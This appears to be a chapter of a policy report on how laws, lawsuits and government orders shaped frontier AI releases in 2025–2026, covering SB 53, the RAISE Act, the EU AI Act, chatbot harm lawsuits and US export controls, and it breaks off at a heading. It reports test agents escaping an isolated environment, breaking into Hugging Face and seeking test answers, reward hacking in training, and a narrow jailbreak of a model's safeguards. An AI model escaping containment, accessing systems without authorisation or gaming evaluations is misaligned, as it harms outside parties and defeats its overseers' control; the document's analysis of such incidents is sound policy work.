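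The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A large developer must:

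1. publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of models inside the company, and comply with it;
2. publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
3. publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with a summary of the risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played;
4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
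5. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

Most large developers already did some of this, but the law now requires them to "comply with" their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only criticism. Now California's attorney general can sue it. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in the top tier.

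SB 53 would also have helped settle the argument over Gemini, because it would have required Google to publish its report by the day it opened the preview. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but a company would struggle to claim that exemption for a product that anyone could use for ordinary work.

The law's whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The clauses do not cover reports to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First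 Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that an employee who sues can win only an injunction and legal fees. The federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced would offer twice the lost pay.

### An attack that nobody had to report

Few events count as critical safety incidents under SB 53, but a developer must report any that do to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

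When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had no duty under SB 53 to tell California, according to KQED. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED took this exception to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to escape. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show that the models used deception and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

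OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed it, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI called itself a supporter of SB 53, since the company had not backed the bill until Newsom signed it.

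The request came in the last days of the legislative session. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, one setting criteria for independent verification bodies and the other creating a public register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later he told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Auditors could eventually check claims that the public now has to take on trust, but neither step provided those checks that summer.

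### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman described as the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating that framework and therefore the law.

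According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with a High cybersecurity rating, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

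The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

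Neither side's statements make clear how SB 53 affects this argument. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception covers only statements. If OpenAI misread its own framework, good faith might excuse its claim to have complied, but not the missing safeguards. If the system card changed the framework instead of explaining it, OpenAI had to publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days.

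Before 2026 OpenAI alone decided what its framework meant, but now a court could decide if the attorney general brings a case. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

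The dispute changed nothing for customers, because OpenAI kept the model on sale even though a legal duty was in force. The only visible consequence was some bad publicity. OpenAI's admission that the rule was ambiguous makes a clear-cut violation harder to prove. It also makes the company's stated confidence in its compliance less convincing, because a company that knows a safety rule is unclear can settle its meaning before launching the product.

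### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 requires each developer to write and follow its own rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

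This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The attorney general can check whether a company used a specific safeguard when its framework required it, but almost any conduct would satisfy a commitment only to "appropriate" measures. OpenAI faced an accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because its framework was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the company had done.

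A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has one framework for legal compliance and treats its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 still applies to statements in the voluntary policy, because it forbids developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. But if Anthropic misses a goal that it described only as an ambition, it probably hasn't misled anyone.

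Developers were loosening their promises before SB 53, however, so the law cannot be the only cause. OpenAI removed its fixed limit on risk after safeguards in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when the law was already in force, but blamed competition and the lack of federal action. Promises can also be vague without being legally enforceable. Wang and colleagues found some of the White House commitments, including one simply to protect children, so general that they questioned whether such promises meant anything.

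Supporters can answer that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their promises. A developer must follow its published framework. If it changes the framework, it must publish and explain the change. An employee who sees the company ignoring the framework has a protected way to report this to the attorney general. Companies that had never published a framework now have to write one.

The 30-day limit weakens this protection. A company could loosen a rule the day before it releases a model and explain the change almost a month later. The change would be hard to hide completely, because the report due on release day must summarise the steps the company took to follow its framework. A careful reader might notice that a step was missing, but customers would already be using the model.

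There is little evidence yet of how much the law deters companies from staying silent. Anthropic explained its retreat from the pause at length, but it had published its revisions before any statute required it to. OpenAI's case offers slightly more evidence of an effect, because the company explained its reading of the disputed clause on the day it released the model, when it might otherwise have said nothing. Publicity did not make either company reverse its decision. The law makes it riskier for a company to lie about its safety policy, but it does very little to make companies adopt demanding policies.

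### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved a revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The revision brought the law closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revision also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

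The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must all document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
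|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Safety standard | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | A legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
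| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None; civil penalties only | None; civil penalties only | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

New York's shorter deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. It probably would not have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because New York defines an incident in nearly the same way as California. The more important difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could close a gap without passing another law.

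The European law differs more fundamentally, because a developer cannot satisfy it just by following its own weak plan. The Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. The code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty still applies to Meta. Specialists disagree about whether to call the code regulation because it is an optional way to comply with a compulsory law.

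The AI Act also sends most risk information to officials. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers must publish their reports. European officials may therefore learn more about a model than Californians do, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the officials used the information.

### Looking for a release that these laws changed

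There is no public case in which SB 53 or the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models led a company to delay a launch, withdraw a model or change what customers received. The closest candidate is GPT-5.3-Codex, which launched and stayed on sale. The RAISE Act is not yet in force.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold, The Next Web reported. The company said it was not pausing research or customer products, so existing users lost nothing, though the pause may have delayed future models. No statute required the pause, and SB 53 had not required a report of the attack that prompted it. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Business Insider doubted that such restraint would spread, because only the leading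 companies were in a position to do it.

Some effects of these laws may not be publicly visible. SB 53 requires a safety report by release day, so a developer whose tests are running late may now postpone a launch by a few days without saying why. A company may also add a safeguard because its lawyers read the framework more closely than its engineers did. In Europe, an official may ask for changes privately. California and New York plan to publish yearly summaries of the incidents companies report, but these will be anonymous and will not cover postponed launches.

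The American laws also make delay an unattractive way to comply. A developer whose model does not meet its framework can wait until it does, or it can amend the framework, which is usually much cheaper. Even the penalty for a breach is small compared with the cost of delay. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest size subject to the full duties, takes in nearly $10 million a week, almost ten times the maximum fine for a single violation. Delaying one model would not stop all of its sales, and a breach could also bring several penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. But the fine alone is unlikely to decide whether a major developer launches on time.

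Congress may replace the state laws before anyone has tested them properly. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators would also override the state laws, but want to replace them with something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, a power that neither California nor New York has given its officials.

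## Lawsuits and investigations after harm

SB 53 and the AI Act have not yet visibly changed a release, but companies have altered several products under pressure from much older laws. Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law apply to AI developers as they do to carmakers, so a person who believes a chatbot caused an injury can sue without a law specific to chatbots.

### How a lawsuit reaches a product

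A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which an injured person or a state attorney general alleges what the company did and which law it broke. Lawyers write complaints to persuade. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the case moves into discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. An attorney general can often demand information earlier by issuing a subpoena, which is legally binding. Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI in August 2026, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

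Most cases that reach this stage end in a settlement, in which the company pays or promises something, usually without admitting fault. Otherwise a judge or jury decides the case, and the judge may issue an injunction, an order to stop or change a practice.

A company often changes its product long before a lawsuit is decided. Once it has read a complaint, it can hardly claim it didn't know about the danger, so the next injured user will have a stronger case. Fixing the product does limited harm to the company's defense, because American judges generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, though California allows it in some product-defect cases. Discovery is also unpleasant, even for a company that expects to win. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but the public still heard Murati's testimony about Altman.

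The general duty not to injure people through carelessness was in force in all the cases below. Nobody knew how courts would apply it to a chatbot, so the fairest label for most of these cases is "in force but untested."

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were among the engineers who left Google because it would not release its chatbots. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of Character.AI's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

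Character.AI introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families then sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in effect from that date.

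The ban came 20 months after Sewell's death and a year after the lawsuit, without a court order. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed it to pressure from lawmakers as well as lawsuits. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban affected a fairly small part of its audience.

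The lawsuits probably cost Character.AI much more. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform unless a buyer would keep it running. With such high costs, the company might have failed even without the lawsuits, but they made it harder to save.

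The bankruptcy also showed that the ban, the product of two years of legal pressure, was an internal norm with little legal force. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company also planned to auction its users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors, on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

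Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders knew the risks because Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot on safety grounds. That refusal was a warning about a similar product at another company. Because Garcia settled, no jury will decide whether Character.AI's managers ignored warnings from their own staff.

### The Raine family and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. OpenAI acknowledged the day they sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

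In September OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began giving a stricter version of ChatGPT to users its error-prone age-estimation system classified as under 18.

OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the complaint, when ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without them, so the lawsuit very probably affected the timing. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware also gave OpenAI reason to hurry. They had met its lawyers and written to the company about children's safety, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, and they were reviewing the reorganisation that OpenAI wanted to complete that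 autumn. By late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

OpenAI has not published what the changes cost. The parental controls help only families who link their accounts, and parents will do this only if they know their child uses ChatGPT and see a reason to supervise that use.

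The Raines allege that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm and that nobody intervened. If so, the company's systems detected the risk, but it had not arranged for anyone to act on the warnings. The Raines also cite the hurried testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The flattering GPT-4o update that made some testers uneasy cannot have contributed, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he had thought about suicide for years and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT suggested more than 100 times that he seek help.

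### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's case began on 14 August 2025, when the news agency Reuters published parts of a leaked internal rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and other senators sent their own questions. *California AG to AI Industry* (Werner, 2025) reports that 45 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies, including Meta, on 25 August about the risks to children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use the ordinary assistant.

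The senators could demand answers but could not order Meta to change anything. The attorneys general could sue, and New Mexico's was about to take Meta to trial over children's safety when the company suspended the characters. Meta therefore faced at least the threat of legal enforcement. It probably lost little money by suspending the characters, since they were a new sideline and nearly all its revenue comes from advertising.

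Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the rulebook, so the passages were not an oversight. Emails from the New Mexico case, which became public in January 2026, show that Meta's child-safety staff had objected two years earlier to romantic companions involving minors. Meta replied that the state had selected the emails to give a misleading picture. Even so, the emails are stronger evidence of an ignored warning than anything public in the Character.AI or Raine cases.

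### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X let users edit photographs posted on the network by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases children, without consent.

On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature on its network to paying subscribers, which British officials condemned as turning an unlawful service into a premium one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Bonta opened one in California on 14 January. Later that day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

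Both Asian countries restored access by early February after X gave them assurances. Reuters reporters tested Grok that month by asking for sexualised pictures of people and telling it that those people had not consented. Despite the restrictions, Grok still met most of their requests.

The order of events suggests that official action caused the second restriction. X's first response may even have sold subscriptions, but the second meant giving up a popular feature that had drawn attention to Grok. A coalition that included the Midas Project had warned in August 2025 that people would use xAI's image tools this way. The Washington Post later reported that X's own safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, though its sources were anonymous.

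### How quickly companies responded

| Case | Harm | Legal or official action | First change | Stronger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | October 2024 | November 2025 |
| ChatGPT (Raine) | April 2025 | Lawsuit, August 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Meta's chatbots | No single date; press report in August 2025 | Senate inquiry, August 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
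| Grok's image editing | From late December 2025 | Blocks and investigations, January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |

Each company made its first change within about five weeks of a lawsuit or public exposure. In the two suicide cases, the longer delays came before the lawsuits, while the harm was hidden in private conversations that the families had to find and take to a lawyer. Grok's pictures were visible to anyone on X, and governments could block the service without first proving a case in court.

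### Florida and eight more states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. It also sued Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and defective design. Florida wants damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was unsafe, marketed it as suitable for children, and cut the planned testing of GPT-4o from months to about a week. People familiar with the launch have disagreed about whether a week was enough.

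Florida prosecutors are criminally investigating ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. This may be easier to prove than responsibility for a death, because the states can concentrate on what OpenAI told customers and what it knew. But a company can correct a misleading claim by withdrawing it, without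 changing the product.

OpenAI has not publicly attributed any change in ChatGPT to these nine lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix note that similar state claims against Meta over teenagers' social media use ended in a major settlement in August.

### California and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack at the centre of California's lawsuit took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said its Safety and Security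 Committee would oversee a review.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that described warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating and accessing the internet without authorisation. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods the company had not intended. It conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Of the five cases, this one is the clearest on internal warnings because the company itself published the dates.

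On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

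According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Four days before California sued, four non-profits had accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of violating the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving several developers. But OpenAI still failed, even if other laboratories did too, and its reply does not explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

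California's lawsuit against OpenAI has not changed what customers can use. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model in August, nearly three months before the lawsuit, while it re-evaluated its safety practices. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If that is right, OpenAI must have planned the arrangement before the complaint arrived, though it knew it was under investigation.

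### Why rules about releases missed the attack

Many AI rules apply only when a company offers a model to others. SB 53 requires a safety report by release day, and China exempts models that a company uses only internally. Product liability ordinarily concerns something the defendant sold or supplied. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, so no customer had received it and OpenAI had no launch to postpone.

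Testing can also be more dangerous than release. California alleges that, during experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards that it includes in public models. There is a good reason to do this, since a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses to hack. But public safety then depends on how well the developer isolates the test, and a review of the finished product happens too late to check that.

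California's claims avoid this difficulty because neither depends on a release. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. A state law in force since January 2026 also bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Iowa's October lawsuit similarly includes a separate count about agent testing.

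### Proof, money and time

California could sue over escaping test agents whether or not legislators had foreseen them. This flexibility is liability's main advantage over a statute like SB 53, which apparently did not even require a report of the attack. But a general duty gives developers little guidance. A company can read SB 53 to find out when its report is due, but it may not learn what counts as an unfair way to test a model until a judge rules.

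Plaintiffs also have to prove what caused the harm. The link is direct where Grok made the pictures and OpenAI's agents broke into the servers. It is much harder to prove in a suicide or a shooting, where a person acted between the system and the injury. The family must usually show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot's conduct, and that the company should have foreseen it. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case. Chat logs help because they preserve every word, but no one can tell from them what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot.

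The penalties may be too small to matter to a large developer. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. An injunction restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the fines, and would protect the public more directly.

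All these lawsuits came after someone was hurt or a system was breached. They can still lead to changes that protect later users, as Character.AI's ban probably did, but this works best for injuries that happen one at a time. A single disaster could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, so the threat of compensation would not reflect the full risk. A company can also go bankrupt before it pays ordinary claims. Character.AI's bankruptcy automatically paused most private lawsuits against it, and any family that had not settled must now compete with the company's other creditors.

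## US national-security orders on model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which ordinarily restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic's most capable public model off the market three days after its launch. The government did not publicly allege that the model had injured anyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its own new model because officials had asked it to.

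| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of advanced models | No change |
| 9 June | – | Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to either model | Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
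| 26 June | Commerce exempted certain partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | Those partners regained Mythos 5; OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Fable 5 returned the next day |
| 8 July | The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July |
| Early August | Officials finished the review framework and kept it secret | No announced change |

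### The executive order and its disclaimer

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

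Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

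Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a stark contradiction of the order. Politically it was, but the order's disclaimer applies only to the section on voluntary review, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The disclaimer therefore did not promise developers that no agency would block a release.

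The order is also vague about what happens after the review. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal essay, points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no deadline for a later public release. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

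### How a letter about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

Lawyers call this kind of directive an "is-informed" letter. Export regulations allow the Commerce Department to inform a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, even if no published rule requires one. The government does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons programmes.

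The letter to Anthropic covered far more people. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. This included, for example, a Canadian living in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers and left its older models running. The order did not bar Americans from using the two models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

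The legal basis for the letter was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

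Mayer Brown found several novelties in the way Commerce used these powers:

- Commerce had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send it requests over the internet. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
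- A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Its sponsors would hardly need the bill if the department already had that power.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which probably left the court little to decide. For a release decision, though, a duty counts as in force if the company has to obey it at the time. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied within hours.

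### What the jailbreak showed

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5, one of the best hacking tools in the world. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials feared hostile actors could do this.

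Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. As the company understood it, a user essentially asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, outside firms and the American and British governments. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

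The company later tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

If these results are right, Chinese intelligence could have got everything in the report from a Chinese model, so withdrawing Fable 5 kept none of it from them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the report, so either could have exposed a false claim. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the dispute.

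The government's decision looks more reasonable given what officials knew on 12 June. In April, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general sale. Now a large technology company was warning senior officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards, and nobody could be sure that the same method would not produce something worse. A suspension of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend, but the rest of the delay is harder to justify. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could do the same thing, and government testers could have checked this quickly.

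### What Anthropic agreed to

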